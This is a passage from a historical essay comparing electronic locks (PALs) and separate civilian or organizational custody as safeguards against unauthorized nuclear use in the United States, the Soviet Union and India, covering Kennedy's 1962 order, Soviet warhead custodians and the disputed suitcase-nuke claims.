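A second reply is that the custodians on those bases could not prevent seizure either. A handful of Americans on an allied airfield, surrounded by the host's troops, could not have held out for long, although their presence meant that the host would have to use force and so cause a grave breach between allies. The lock has to be compared with that detachment, not with a well-guarded depot far from any aircraft. On an alert runway, the lock adds a barrier that remains if the guards are overpowered. This reply does not show that a lock is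 as good as keeping the warhead somewhere else.

Pender was more disturbed by a second Pentagon paper, in which the Joint Chiefs found the existing arrangements satisfactory. It gave him the impression that units in the field would use their weapons when they saw fit, without waiting for the president. An electronic lock could prevent this even after the weapons were mated, when separate custody no longer could.

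### What Kennedy ordered in 1962

President Kennedy had come to office wanting to put "the nuclear genie back in the bottle", at least in Europe. On June 6, 1962, he signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, which committed the government to buy locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. "Permissive link" was an early name for the PAL.

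Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, had prepared the choice in a memorandum of May 29. He listed four things that a lock might be for, in order of technical difficulty:

- stopping a single mentally disturbed person
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
- preventing unauthorized use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat
- making sure that nobody could use a weapon after seizing it by force.

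Wiesner thought existing measures guarded at least partly against the disturbed individual, and that the new equipment would add "probably decisive" protection. He also expected it to deter the troops holding the weapons. He left the legal question to others, but on seizure he agreed in effect with Pender that, without a self-destruct mechanism, which engineers had yet to develop, no lock could guarantee that captors would never use a weapon.

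He also conceded that the available equipment "leaves something to be desired". Some bombs would get only a mechanical combination lock as a stopgap, and for certain short-range weapons the plan was to store the arming plugs in safes that could destroy their contents. He had no hardware for the Davy Crockett, a very small weapon that infantry might carry close to the front, where the danger of a hasty shot was perhaps greatest.

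Wiesner's largest concession was that any level of command could hold the codes, including, if circumstances required it, the American custodian with the unit in the field. He offered this as reassurance, because the force would then be as ready as it had been without locks. But he acknowledged that it would also be under no tighter control. A lock whose code is held by the custodian depends on the custodian just as much as an arming plug does. The locks gave the government the option of central control, which it had only while the codes were held centrally.

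Wiesner priced five versions of the program. The smallest, at about $3 million, would have covered only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on quick alert, which by then numbered four per squadron. Kennedy chose the largest, which also covered American forces based in Britain and naval aircraft on carriers in European waters. It would cost about $23 million, and Wiesner estimated that installation would finish in August 1964.

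### Why the military resisted, and what it gained

General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, put the military's case to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in September 1962. He accepted that locks had a use where foreign nationals might get hold of a weapon. But he doubted that the government should move quickly, or perhaps at all, to lock weapons strictly in American hands. He argued that communications would be tenuous in a nuclear war. If an explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the codes, American troops would be left with weapons that did not work, "disarmed in effect" by a device developed in a hurry.

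Lemnitzer's doubt had practical grounds. Holifield's group had found one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris. The Kennedy administration's own task force had reached a similar view a year earlier. *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*, a memorandum that Secretary of State Dean Rusk sent to Kennedy in October 1961, reported the task force's fear that an enemy might destroy the weapons before anyone could authorize their use. Holifield shared part of Lemnitzer's doubt. The committee had wanted locks to protect against seizure on allied soil, and he thought that locking weapons aboard American ships would cause delay for no benefit. Officials around the president preferred to treat American and allied forces alike, partly to avoid insulting the allies.

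Wiesner had a good answer to the point about communications. A crew needs an order before it may fire, and any channel that can carry the order can also carry the code. If neither arrives, the lock prevents only a launch that the crew had no authority to make. This answer fails where a president has authorized use in advance, as Eisenhower did in 1956 for the air defense of the United States. A commander with that authority also needs the code in advance, so the lock no longer restrains the commander.

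Locks could also gain the military permission to have more weapons closer to the fighting. General Lauris Norstad, the NATO commander, had told Kennedy that he wanted to avoid giving nuclear weapons to front-line units, which might fire them rather than let them be captured. Rusk drafted a reply for Kennedy asking whether this would affect weapons such as the Davy Crockett, "at least before the permissive link is available". The drafters evidently thought the lock might make forward deployment tolerable.

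The United States then deployed more weapons as it developed and adopted locks. In April 1962 Kennedy issued an order that ended a freeze on new weapons for allied forces and told the Atomic Energy Commission to develop the locks urgently. The official record, *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962), shows that allied forces would go from about 500 warheads to about 1,580 by July. Holifield asked whether the locks would be installed first, and Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said they would not. In 1964 President Johnson's deployment order applied Kennedy's lock policy to American forces overseas, and the plan it approved roughly doubled the number of weapons supporting allied forces in NATO. By May 1965 more than 5,900 American nuclear weapons were in Western Europe, with about 1,800 more planned over the following year.

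The incentive is easier to document than any change of heart among the generals. Still, according to the US Department of Defense history, by 1966 the Joint Chiefs' main dispute with civilian officials over these weapons was about limits on their number. The generals probably found a lock that might fail in war easier to accept than Washington's refusal to send the warhead.

### When the locks went in

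Wikipedia says the installation was completed in September 1962, which cannot be right. That month the Joint Committee was still discussing the $23.3 million the administration had requested to develop and produce the devices. In May, Seaborg had told the committee that work might begin with the Jupiters that summer, and that the Jupiters alone might take until the end of the year or until the next fall.

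The project received the highest national priority only on March 22, 1963 (The President and the Bomb, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*). In August the Defense Department put off a decision on locks for the new Minuteman missile until a feasibility report was ready (The President and the Bomb, *Permissive Link for Minuteman*). On November 13, Kennedy was still asking for a summary of procedures for the devices (memorandum described in The President and the Bomb, 2018). The following July, a month before Wiesner's target date, the deputy secretary of defense wrote to the White House about changes to the installation of the devices on various weapons (letter listed in The President and the Bomb, *Document Library*).

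The work was still unfinished ten months after its target date. On June 1, 1965, Johnson ordered locks installed in NATO weapons on the European continent "at the earliest practicable date", with priority for those on quick alert. Officials were still ordering locks for weapons in the Pacific in 1968. The fear that weapons could be seized also persisted, as the 1974 scare over American weapons in Greece and Turkey showed.

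### Replacement or repair

These dates make it hard to claim that locks replaced civilian custody. The push for readiness had ended separate custody for most of the American force before there were any locks. The military held about 82 percent of the stockpile in 1959, three years before Kennedy ordered the first locks. Allied aircraft were on alert with complete weapons by July 1960. Minuteman missiles already had their warheads attached while officials were still studying whether to lock them.

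Locks may have made the last step easier. The official history says that the commission's work with the military on safety, security, and command and control helped to ease the transfer. But neither Seaborg nor the history mentions locks among the reasons for it. In 1966 Seaborg cited duplicated staff and the small share of weapons involved, and the history adds speed.

Many officials saw civilian command of the military, rather than locks, as the substitute for civilian custody. When the commission complained in 1961 that moving weapons to military bases was eroding civilian control, Gilpatric flatly disagreed, since the Defense Department had a civilian secretary who answered to the president. By his reasoning, the country had lost nothing that a device needed to restore. But civilian command settles only who gives the orders. The locks made a real difference in protecting against a crew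 or local commander who acted without orders.

In Europe the locks arrived in time to matter, but they did not replace separate custody there either. American detachments kept holding the warheads for allied aircraft and missiles, and the locks strengthened their control over weapons already loaded. White House officials seem to have understood the locks that way. At the briefing in May 1962, a member of the committee's staff asked whether the government would explain publicly how it kept custody of bombs on alert aircraft. The officials answered that it had done so in general terms, but that more detail would be undesirable at least until the permissive link had made American custody more effective.

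## The case for separate custody: weapons and users in different organizations

While American officials argued over locks in the early 1960s, Soviet weapons had none. A Soviet missile regiment of that period could have a missile on duty, a trained crew and a convincing order but no warhead, because another organization kept the warheads elsewhere. Advocates of separate custody think no device can match this arrangement, because anyone who wants the weapon has to get the warhead from people with their own commander and orders.

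### How the Soviet Union kept warheads away from its troops

The earliest Soviet bombs were so complicated that they were almost automatically kept separate from the troops who would use them. They were stored as components, and only specialized crews could assemble them. According to Podvig, the weapons industry stored and assembled the bombs for roughly the first decade, and was also responsible for delivering them to the troops. The first custodian was therefore outside the armed forces, as in the United States. Releasing the bombs apparently required a joint decision by the country's political and military leaders.

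The First Main Directorate, a body under the Council of Ministers, originally carried out the Soviet atomic project. According to *12th Main Directorate*, a background page from the Federation of American Scientists, this body merged after the first Soviet test in 1949 with a Defense Ministry department that had been studying American nuclear weapons. The merged organization was the forerunner of the ministry's 12th Main Directorate, which took over the warheads in 1958.

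At first the new custodian kept the old arrangement. Its units held the warheads in dedicated storage sites, while early ballistic missiles were on duty without them. Bombers were not kept on alert with bombs aboard, and Podvig finds no sign that they ever flew patrols with them. If an order came, the directorate's own people would take the weapons out of storage, move them to a designated point and mate them to their delivery systems. The order had to include an authorization code, which they would compare with one the General Staff had distributed in advance. The Soviet system therefore also used codes, but the people who held the warheads checked them.

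The custodians were cut off from the forces they served. Saichuk, in *Soviet nuclear support troops ("mute" troops) and exercise "Uranium-6"*, quotes a 1964 report in which the chief of staff of the Kyiv Military District wrote that his headquarters did not correspond with the directorate's units on its territory and had no accurate record of their real names or locations. A district commander planning a mutiny would therefore have had trouble finding some of the custodians he needed to recruit.

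In 1962 the directorate took this system to Cuba. Colonel Nikolai Beloborodov, who headed the Soviet nuclear arsenal there, took orders from the directorate's chief. He reported in writing to the defense minister and only orally to General Pliyev, who commanded the Soviet forces on the island. Beloborodov wrote in *The War was Averted* that one purpose of the strict limits on access was to "eliminate the possibility of unsanctioned actions". As the crisis grew, his men moved some warheads closer to the most remote combat units so that a handover would take less time once the order came. The custodians still held these warheads, but there was less distance to protect against unauthorized use.

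The KGB, the Soviet security service, also had a part in this. Soviet records show that it guarded nuclear sites and kept them secret. Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, cites a 1947 decree that put 1,400 of the security service's guards at the warhead design center in Sarov, and a KGB annual report for 1967 that describes camouflaging weapon depots against satellites. The evidence that the KGB held the warheads is much weaker. FAS's *Special Departments in the Armed Forces* attributes to unnamed "Western sources" the claim that the KGB stored and transported them until the late 1960s, which does not fit Podvig's account or Beloborodov's. A source told the CIA (1963) that an artillery directorate stored and transported the warheads and coordinated the security of the sites with the KGB. Spring (1991), in *Who Controls the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal?*, wrote that military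 and KGB personnel controlled the strategic weapons, but cited nothing for it. Some of the confusion may go back to the first years of the atomic project, when the secret police chief Lavrenti Beria directed it and security generals held key posts in its plants, which would have made it hard to separate the industry from the security service.

### What a custodian can do that a lock cannot

The simplest advantage of separate custody is that it keeps warheads out of the users' possession, a point the American debate over locks had already raised. A mutinous crew without a warhead has nothing to tamper with, sell or hold for ransom.

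Separation also makes preparing a weapon slow and hard to hide from the leadership. Entering a code takes seconds and may look like any other work at a console. To arm a Soviet missile from storage, the custodians had to load special vehicles, form a convoy with cranes, radio trucks and guards, and meet the missile troops at an agreed place. Saichuk describes such convoys traveling 500 kilometers. Dozens of people would have known about the move, and any of them might have reported it. *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy* (De Andreis and Calogero, 1995) also repeats an account in which each stored weapon sat on a sensor that would alert the central command if anyone moved it improperly.

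Warhead movements that are visible to the leadership can still be hidden from an enemy. In Cuba, Beloborodov's men carried warheads in ordinary canvas-covered trucks with household goods on display. Thirty years later, Americans who met him still wanted to know where the warheads had been.

The custodian can also refuse to release weapons. In peacetime, the directorate's units could issue warheads only on a written order from the Chief of the General Staff. Late in 1975 General V. G. Kulikov, who then held that post, visited a missile regiment and orally ordered the nearby storage base to deliver four warheads. To his surprise, the base refused. Its head came to the command post, asked to speak to Kulikov alone because the subject was top secret, and explained the rule. Kulikov backed down and admitted that the man was right.

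This is good evidence that a custodian will stand up to a very senior officer. It is weaker evidence of independent judgment, because the head of the base objected to the form of the order and would presumably have obeyed the same order on paper. A lock also checks only the form of an order, but it accepts the right code from anyone. The head of the base could see who was asking, hear how he asked, and take time to raise the matter in private.

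The incident also points to a weakness in the system after 1958. The missile troops and the custodians had different chiefs, but both belonged to the Defense Ministry, and one general could sign the release. Plotters who had won over the ministry's leaders would not have needed anyone outside it, while under the earlier arrangement they would have needed the weapons industry too. The case for separate custody is therefore strongest for the Soviet Union's first decade as a nuclear power, when the two organizations were most independent of each other.

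### Why the second guard should come from somewhere else

A two-person rule already requires any plotter to find an accomplice, but it can protect less when both people work for the same organization, because a shared cause, such as an order from a commander they both trust, could turn them together. Suppose, using invented figures, that two guards watch a warhead and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning disloyal for private reasons. If the two are independent, both turn 1 time in a million. Adding a shared cause that turns both together 1 time in 10,000 makes the total risk about 100 times greater.

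| Illustrative case | Chance that both guards turn |
|---|---|
| Private reasons only, 1 in 1,000 each | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The same, plus a shared cause of 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 9,900 |
| Private risk halved, shared cause unchanged | About 1 in 9,975 |
| Private risk unchanged, shared cause cut to 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 91,000 |

Halving the chance that each guard turns for private reasons might take a great deal of extra screening, and it would reduce the risk that both turn by less than 1 percent. Making the shared cause ten times rarer would cut that risk to about a ninth. Adding a third guard from the same unit would hardly help, since whatever turned the first two would probably turn the third.

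Two colleagues in one unit, such as the officers of a missile crew, are a weak safeguard against a cause that affects them both, because they hear the same news and obey the same commander. Using rival agencies is meant to remove those shared influences. The Soviet state went further and put KGB "special departments" inside the armed forces, where they recruited informers among the soldiers and reported to the KGB rather than to the local commander. But the agencies also had to cooperate, and close cooperation may weaken rivalry. The Jamestown Foundation's *Do the Russians Know Where Their Nuclear Weapons Are* describes the Defense Ministry's warhead directorate coordinating very closely in the 1990s with the military counterintelligence branch of the FSB, one of the KGB's successors.

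People in different organizations can also come to think alike because they face the same danger. One night during the Cuban crisis, Beloborodov and officers from his group stood on the shore watching American aircraft and warships, and asked themselves what they would do if war came. They agreed to fight alongside the Cubans. Beloborodov judged that the Soviet side was outnumbered ten to one in conventional arms, and that only tactical nuclear weapons could stop a massive landing. He also thought that using them would be "the beginning of the end", and nothing in his account suggests that he would have released a warhead without orders. But the custodians had reached a view of the battle that the combat troops may well have shared, and rivalry between their headquarters in Moscow would not have changed that.

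### India's divided weapons

India maintained separate custody without a police state, and it went further than the Soviet Union by dividing the weapon itself. At least through the mid-2000s, according to Arceneaux, the Department of Atomic Energy kept the pits, the fissile cores of the weapons. The Defense Research and Development Organization, a government laboratory network, kept the other parts, such as triggers and detonators. The armed forces had the missiles and aircraft, but no direct access to any warhead component.

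Putting these pieces together takes four steps: arming the weapons, dispersing them, mating them and releasing them to the military. The prime minister's office must authorize each step, and the two-person rule applies throughout. Arceneaux borrows the term "super-PAL" for the arrangement because dispersal and disassembly serve the same purpose as a lock. Someone would have had to corrupt two civilian organizations to steal a usable weapon, and the military as well to fire it from a missile.

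India's armed forces have stayed out of politics, and Arceneaux sees no serious domestic threat to the government in the history of the nuclear program, so fear of an imminent mutiny does not explain India's separate custody. A retired admiral, Arun Prakash, told him that civilian leaders worried about giving the military a means of exerting power at home. India's record shows that a democracy can run such a system for years, but it is little evidence of whether the system would stop a coup, because nobody has attempted one.

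The division has become harder to keep as India has moved to missiles in canisters, sealed tubes in which a missile can be stored with its warhead already attached. Such a missile can be launched much sooner, but the scientists no longer hold a part that the crew needs. India's sea-based missiles all use canisters. Officials and officers whom Arceneaux interviewed in 2019 expected technical and administrative controls to keep these weapons under civilian authority. Balraj Nagal, a former head of the command that operates India's nuclear forces, called the change a "natural evolution".

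They may be right, but they were describing a replacement for separate custody. Arceneaux thinks India probably has an equivalent of a PAL, with centrally held codes that crews need late in the process, although the people he interviewed kept the details confidential. He expects tight political control to last, and notes that Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang take the opposing view. For canister missiles, at least, India appears to be moving from separate custody to locks for the sake of speed, as the United States did earlier.

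### What separation costs

The most serious objection to separate custody is that it causes delay under attack, and the Soviet record supports it. In 1976 General G. G. Armenopolov, who commanded an army in Belarus, inspected the base that held its warheads and found that 90 percent of the vehicles for carrying and loading missiles had flat tires. He ordered six warheads delivered to his missile brigade within four hours. After 14 hours, no vehicle had left the parking area. In a 1979 exercise in the Odessa district, the missile troops and the warhead convoy got lost on the way to their meeting point, and both missed the radio signal to begin the handover.

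The flat tires were a maintenance failure that a good inspector could have fixed without giving the missile brigade its warheads. The secrecy that protected the custodians was harder to fix. Saichuk writes that Bulgarian troops spent years practicing the delivery of Soviet warheads with Mi-4 helicopters. Nobody had told them what a warhead weighed, and they learned almost by accident that the Mi-4 could not carry one.

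A better reply is that delay matters less to a state that expects warning. Podvig thinks Soviet planners in the 1960s expected a crisis to give them time to ready their forces, and expected enough launchers to survive an attack or fire first. This reply fails for a state that fears a surprise attack and has few weapons. The Soviet Union also stopped relying on this reasoning in the second half of the 1960s, when it began handing silo missiles to their crews with the warheads installed.

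Late mating can also provoke an attack. Arceneaux points out that when a state joins its warheads to its missiles in a crisis purely for defense, its enemy may mistake this for preparations for an attack and decide to strike first. Disguised convoys can reduce this danger, but no government can be sure they will go unnoticed.

Weapons at sea are the clearest exception to separate custody, since a ship cannot return to a depot for its warheads when war begins. When nuclear torpedoes and naval missiles entered Soviet service in the late 1950s, the custodians handed them over to the crews once the weapons were aboard. A state could instead send a custodian to sea, as the Soviet Union did with the first warheads it shipped to Cuba. On that ship, Beloborodov kept the key to a room that held the controls for scuttling charges, and he and the captain had instructions to decide together whether to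 sink the ship if an enemy tried to capture it. But those warheads were cargo, packed in containers in the hold. A custodian on a warship would live among the crew for months with the weapons ready to use, and would come to share most of the motives that might lead the crew to disobey orders. The alternative is to leave the weapons ashore in peacetime, which gives up much of the reason for putting them at sea.

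Rival organizations may also collude. The KGB and the Defense Ministry had been rivals for decades, yet their heads joined the same attempted coup in August 1991. Rivalry makes a plot less likely but cannot rule one out, especially when both chiefs fear losing the state they serve. Even then, separation requires the plotters to involve the subordinates who would have to open the weapons store and drive the trucks.

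The opposite danger is a fight over the weapons. Armenopolov's inspection shows how one might begin. The head of the local special department accused him of abusing his authority and threatened to report him. Armenopolov posted his signals chief at the communications console to stop anyone from calling the district headquarters or Moscow. He wanted only to test his troops, but a rebel could have done the same, and the second organization is not much use if it cannot call for help. Custodians therefore need their own communications as well as their own commander. In a real fight, they would also need enough troops to hold the depot until help came. One Soviet depot near Kyiv had a guarded perimeter of 17 kilometers, about 700 conscripts and more than 100 officers, and a closed town of 3,200 people. That is a heavy burden for a small nuclear state, especially if it needs several depots.

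A custodian strong enough to resist the army may become a power in its own right. Beria oversaw both the secret police and the atomic project until his fall in 1953. After his execution, his successors purged many security officers and reduced the security service's presence in the nuclear complex. The bomb was only one of the reasons to fear him, but a cautious government would avoid putting it and the secret police under the same person. Governments usually limit the danger by giving the custodian no means of delivery. India went further, since neither of its two civilian custodians had a complete warhead.

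Each further division of custody adds another step before the state can respond, and it can leave the military knowing little about the weapons it is supposed to use. Verghese Koithara, a retired Indian vice admiral, argued that no other nuclear program had involved its armed forces as little as India's. Until 1998 the Indian Air Force was the only service that knew anything about the work on weapons, and until the early 1990s it had only a minor role, even though its pilots would have had to deliver the bombs.

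## Why the Soviet Union added electronic locks

The Soviet Union accepted the drawbacks of separate custody for years and then added coded locks as well. Its experience is the best available test of whether one measure can replace the other. Once Soviet leaders had good locks, they had little reason to keep warheads and missiles apart, which could slow the force, unless locks could not do the custodians' job. In practice they treated different weapons differently, depending mostly on how quickly each had to be ready.

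### How missile crews got their warheads

In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles stood on duty without warheads, which the 12th Main Directorate, the Defense Ministry's custodian, kept in storage. Silo missiles changed this in the second half of the decade. According to Podvig, the directorate's specialists installed the warhead after the missile was in its silo and fueled, then transferred custody of the complete weapon to the missile crew. They installed the warhead last for safety, because two silo missiles had exploded in 1967, early in their deployment, and fueling first left fewer occasions to damage an armed missile.

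The Soviet Union probably had a different reason from the United States for mating these weapons in peacetime. Rival Soviet missile designers were then fighting over strategy in a dispute that became known as the "small civil war", and a government commission settled it in favor of retaliating after an attack had landed. Soviet forces therefore did not have to launch within minutes of a warning, but their missiles had to survive a nuclear attack in hardened silos and then fire. A warhead in a distant depot would have been little use, because a convoy would have had to carry it across a country under bombardment.

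Separate custody no longer applied to these missiles. The launch order still traveled over the armed forces' general-purpose communications, and the first silo missiles probably had no blocking devices. For some years, a Soviet crew may therefore have held a complete weapon with neither a custodian nor a lock to prevent an unauthorized launch. The United States had earlier been in the same position with its alert aircraft in Europe and its first Minuteman missiles.

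### The preliminary command

A strategy of riding out an attack requires a command system that still works afterward. Soviet designers developed one slowly and deliberately, and studied how many people should take part in the decision to launch. In peacetime, the forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The national leadership first had to send what Podvig calls a preliminary command, which connected the channels a launch order would use.

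In a crisis, the General Staff could probably raise the readiness of the forces without the preliminary command. The political leader, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff would then confer over a dedicated network and, if they agreed, send the command from their terminals. This command would not launch any weapons. The leaders would normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before sending the launch order, and they could still choose not to retaliate. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, adds that the launch order carried the release codes and a code to prove it was genuine.

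Before leaders sent the preliminary command, the channel for launch orders was disconnected, so even a perfectly forged order could not have been transmitted in peacetime. But a single decision to send the command removed this barrier for every missile at once. Podvig notes that the threshold for sending it was not prohibitively high, since it launched nothing. Worried leaders might well have sent it early in a crisis. After that, only the release codes and the crews could have prevented an unauthorized launch.

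According to the 2001 chapter, the system would accept even the leader's launch order only after the early-warning network had produced a "missile attack" signal. If the Soviet Union struck first, there would be no attack to detect, so officers at the General Staff's command post would have to generate the signal by hand, on orders from both the supreme commander and the defense minister. If this is right, Soviet engineers had built a partial safeguard against a reckless order from the top, which American locks are not designed to provide.

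That condition is very uncertain. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* says in a note that there is almost no information about the Russian command system. It relies on a few published works, chiefly by Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, and Valery Yarynich, a former officer of the Soviet missile forces.

Yarynich also described a malfunction in the mid-1970s that automatically sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centers of the missile forces. One division obeyed. Officers at all the other centers ignored the order because they could consider whether it made sense, and they recognized it as a mistake. The order was well short of a launch, but the episode shows a limit of any system that relies on codes. A lock checks only a message's form, so it gives no protection when faulty equipment sends a correctly formed message by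 mistake.

### As unlikely as an asteroid

The designers also wanted the system as a whole to make an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Podvig's only source for this is his interview with Gennady Khromov in October 2002, decades after the work began. Khromov may have remembered a formal requirement or just a phrase that engineers liked to use.

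Even as a formal requirement, it would have been imprecise, because the limit depends on the size of the asteroid. By common astronomical estimates, an asteroid a kilometer across hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, and one like the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs about once in 100 million years, or 200 times less often. If designers had chosen the less strict limit and divided it equally among 1,000 missiles, each missile would have been allowed an average of one unauthorized launch in 500 million years.

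No test could confirm such a figure, because it depends on how often officers try to launch without orders and how often they find accomplices. Engineers can estimate how often a switch will fail, but they have no comparable data on mutiny. The criterion was probably more useful as a design rule, since no system could come close to meeting it if a single fault or disloyal officer could cause a launch.

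### When the blocking devices arrived

The Soviet Union probably put electronic locks on its missiles in the 1970s or early 1980s, but even the decade is uncertain because the date is inferred from the system around them. Podvig, drawing on Yarynich's 2003 book and the directorate's semi-official history, says only that the blocking devices came "much later" than the procedures of the late 1950s. In the early 1980s, according to De Andreis and Calogero, a new system began carrying coded permission from the leadership to the commanders of the nuclear forces, which makes most sense if the missiles already needed codes or soon would. By the end of 1991, Soviet accounts described electronic locks on every strategic weapon.

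Blair gave the fullest description of how the locks worked in an early 1992 article that De Andreis and Calogero quote. A launch required a 12-digit key that came from the country's top leaders. The crew first needed the preliminary command, then further codes to physically unblock the ten missiles in its group. It had three tries to enter these codes, a few seconds apart, before the system locked it out. The system also blocked the missiles again automatically after a set time.

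This automatic relocking is an advantage over separate custody. Once a custodian has handed over a warhead, the crew keeps it until somebody comes to take it back, which may be difficult during a crisis. A permission that expires locks the crew out again without anyone having to visit the silo.

The system also took over other parts of the custodian's job. Each launch control center needed at least three people to launch, and any unauthorized attempt automatically raised an alarm at the central command post near Moscow, which could deactivate the missiles. Under separate custody, someone in the warhead convoy might report a plotter. The electronic system gave the leadership a similar warning even though the warhead was already on the missile.

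De Andreis and Calogero also report that a Ukrainian factory named Monolith built the locks for ballistic missiles, although the design center was in St. Petersburg. This arrangement became awkward when Ukraine inherited some of the missiles. The factory's role is also useful evidence that the locks were in regular production, a claim that is harder to exaggerate than a general's assurance that they existed.

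### Locked missiles and locked warheads

The locks Blair described were in the launch system, so they stopped a crew from firing a missile but did not protect a warhead removed from the missile. Many warheads also had a launch sensor like the American ones, a safety device that would hinder a thief too. In the early 1992 article *The Soviet Nuclear Archipelago*, Norris judged that people who got a warhead off its missile would find it very difficult to detonate, though not impossible over the long run. The Soviet Union relied mainly on fences, guards and the silo itself to prevent theft.

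Soviet ships' crews had held their own nuclear weapons since the late 1950s, so separate custody had ended even earlier at sea than in the silos. De Andreis and Calogero write that all categories of Soviet strategic weapons, including submarine missiles, were believed to have coded locks. American submarine crews at the time already had the codes they needed to launch. According to Bellovin, a control system was added to American submarine missiles as late as 1997. If the belief about Soviet locks was correct, the Soviet Union used them at sea well before the United States, which had invented them.

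Less is known about torpedoes and other tactical weapons at sea. Crews also took custody of some of these when a ship sailed, so a lock would have mattered a great deal on them. But the general statements about tactical weapons do not distinguish those at sea from those in storage.

### Older weapons and Lebed's charges

On December 19, 1991, a week before the Soviet Union dissolved, the military newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* asserted that every Soviet tactical nuclear weapon had a lock against unauthorized use. Norris wrote only that most were believed to have one. The Russian analyst Alexander Pikayev, whom De Andreis and Calogero cite, said that old tactical warheads had unreliable mechanical devices or none at all. Pikayev's account is the most believable, because the army's newspaper had good reason to be reassuring that week and even the United States, with a long head start, was slow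 to replace its mechanical locks.

The best-known claim about unlocked weapons came from Aleksandr Lebed, a general who was secretary of Russia's Security Council for a few months in 1996. *Are Suitcase Nukes on the Loose?* (Parrish, 1997) examines it in detail. Lebed said that the Soviet Union had built small demolition charges, each in a case about 60 centimeters long, for special forces to use behind enemy lines. One person could set one off. The charges reportedly lacked the electronic combination locks found in most Soviet tactical weapons, and Lebed said that dozens were missing. In the United States, by contrast, engineers had developed the first coded switch for this type of weapon.

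Lebed's numbers kept changing. Curt Weldon, an American congressman who met him in May 1997, recalled him saying the Soviet Union had made 132 charges and he could account for only 48. A State Department cable about the same meeting gave the total as 100. Lebed later said he had lost his post before he could find out how many there were, and later still that there were "maybe 100, maybe 500". A former deputy supported him, but the deputy lost his own job soon after Lebed did and was hardly independent.

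The official denials were no more reliable. Russian officials first said that all weapons were under control, and then that small nuclear charges had never existed. One general claimed that no nuclear device could weigh less than 200 kilograms, although the United States had deployed a warhead that weighed under 30 kilograms. General Igor Valynkin, who headed the 12th Main Directorate, said that the "nuclear core" of a small charge would have to be "recharged" every three months, but American physicists dismissed this claim when Parrish asked them about it. Parrish concluded that the Soviet Union had probably built small charges of some kind, that there was no convincing evidence that any were missing, and that no outsider could settle the matter.

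Whether the charges had locks is even less certain than whether they existed, since that detail also comes from Lebed. How much a lack of locks would matter depends on who held the charges. Lebed's deputy said that those still in Russia were in proper storage. If so, custodians were protecting them even if they had no locks. But Aleksey Yablokov, a former adviser to President Yeltsin, said that the charges had been made for the KGB and never appeared in the Defense Ministry's records. If he was right, the KGB both held the weapons and would have used them, perhaps without any lock. Valynkin replied that every Soviet weapon went straight from the factory to his directorate.

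### The American offer of 1971

According to Bellovin, the United States offered its lock technology to the Soviet Union in 1971, but the Soviets declined because they preferred "people watching people who watched still other people". The phrase comes from *At the Abyss*, a 2004 memoir by Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the US Air Force. The story thus rests on an American recollection published 33 years after the event, and no known Soviet document supports it.

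Some people who repeat the story add that the Soviet Union never had locks of its own, which is almost certainly wrong, given the later Soviet accounts and the Monolith factory. In another common version, repeated without a source, the Soviet Union developed a similar system after the offer. The refusal is compatible with the later locks, because a government can turn down a rival's equipment, which it would be foolish to trust, and still build its own. But neither version gives evidence that the offer prompted the Soviet program.

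If Moscow did refuse in 1971, silo crews had by then held complete weapons for several years, so "people watching people" could no longer mean that a custodian kept the warhead somewhere else. Bellovin describes three-party control by the military, the KGB and a political officer. This kept some of the rivalry that separate custody relies on, but put the rivals beside the same weapon. Soviet leaders may have believed for a while that these watchers made up for the missing custodian, but they evidently changed their minds, since they later added locks.

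### Whether the locks replaced the custodians

| Weapons | Who held the warheads in peacetime | Locks | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silo missiles | Missile crews, from the second half of the 1960s | In the launch system | Fairly good, though much of it goes back to Blair and Yarynich |
| Submarine missiles | Ships' crews | In the launch system | A general belief among outside experts |
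| Bomber weapons | 12th Main Directorate | Reportedly on all | Soviet accounts from around 1991 |
| Tactical weapons on land | Separate troops or the directorate | On most, but poor or absent on older ones | Sources conflict |
| Tactical weapons on ships | Ships' crews while deployed | Unknown | Very weak |
| Portable demolition charges | The directorate or the KGB, if they existed | Reportedly none | Lebed's disputed account |

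On silo missiles, the locks replaced separate custody in the limited sense that the custodians never came back and the crew could not launch without codes it did not have. The Soviet Union had already removed the custodians to meet the demands of its new strategy, and it probably added the locks years later, so the locks did not make the removal possible. American locks also arrived after the need for readiness had ended separate custody for most of the force.

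The stored weapons are better evidence that Soviet commanders did not think a lock alone made a weapon safe in the hands of its users. The army kept its newer tactical weapons apart from the troops even though they had locks and handing them over would have saved much of the cost of depots and convoys. Norris noted that anyone preparing one of these weapons for launch would have needed the complicity of two groups. The trucks that carried the weapons reportedly would not run until someone entered a secret code on the dashboard, so the custodians were also using locks to strengthen their own control.

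The army moved further toward separate custody when it became worried about theft. Valynkin said that at the beginning of the 1990s, because of the "criminal situation" in Russia, the army transferred all tactical weapons from the arsenals of individual units to his directorate's central stores. Opening a store required the site commander and two other officers. Moving a weapon required a personal order from the head of the directorate, confirmed by the chief of the General Staff. His account suggests that some tactical weapons had been closer to the troops than the usual descriptions of strict separation imply. It also suggests that Russian commanders still wanted a separate custodian even though most of these weapons had locks.

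The custodians may have survived for other reasons. Gorbachev had already announced cuts in tactical weapons in 1991, which would have sent many of them into storage anyway. A directorate with its own troops and budget was also unlikely to propose its own abolition, and the older weapons had poor locks, so those at least needed guards.

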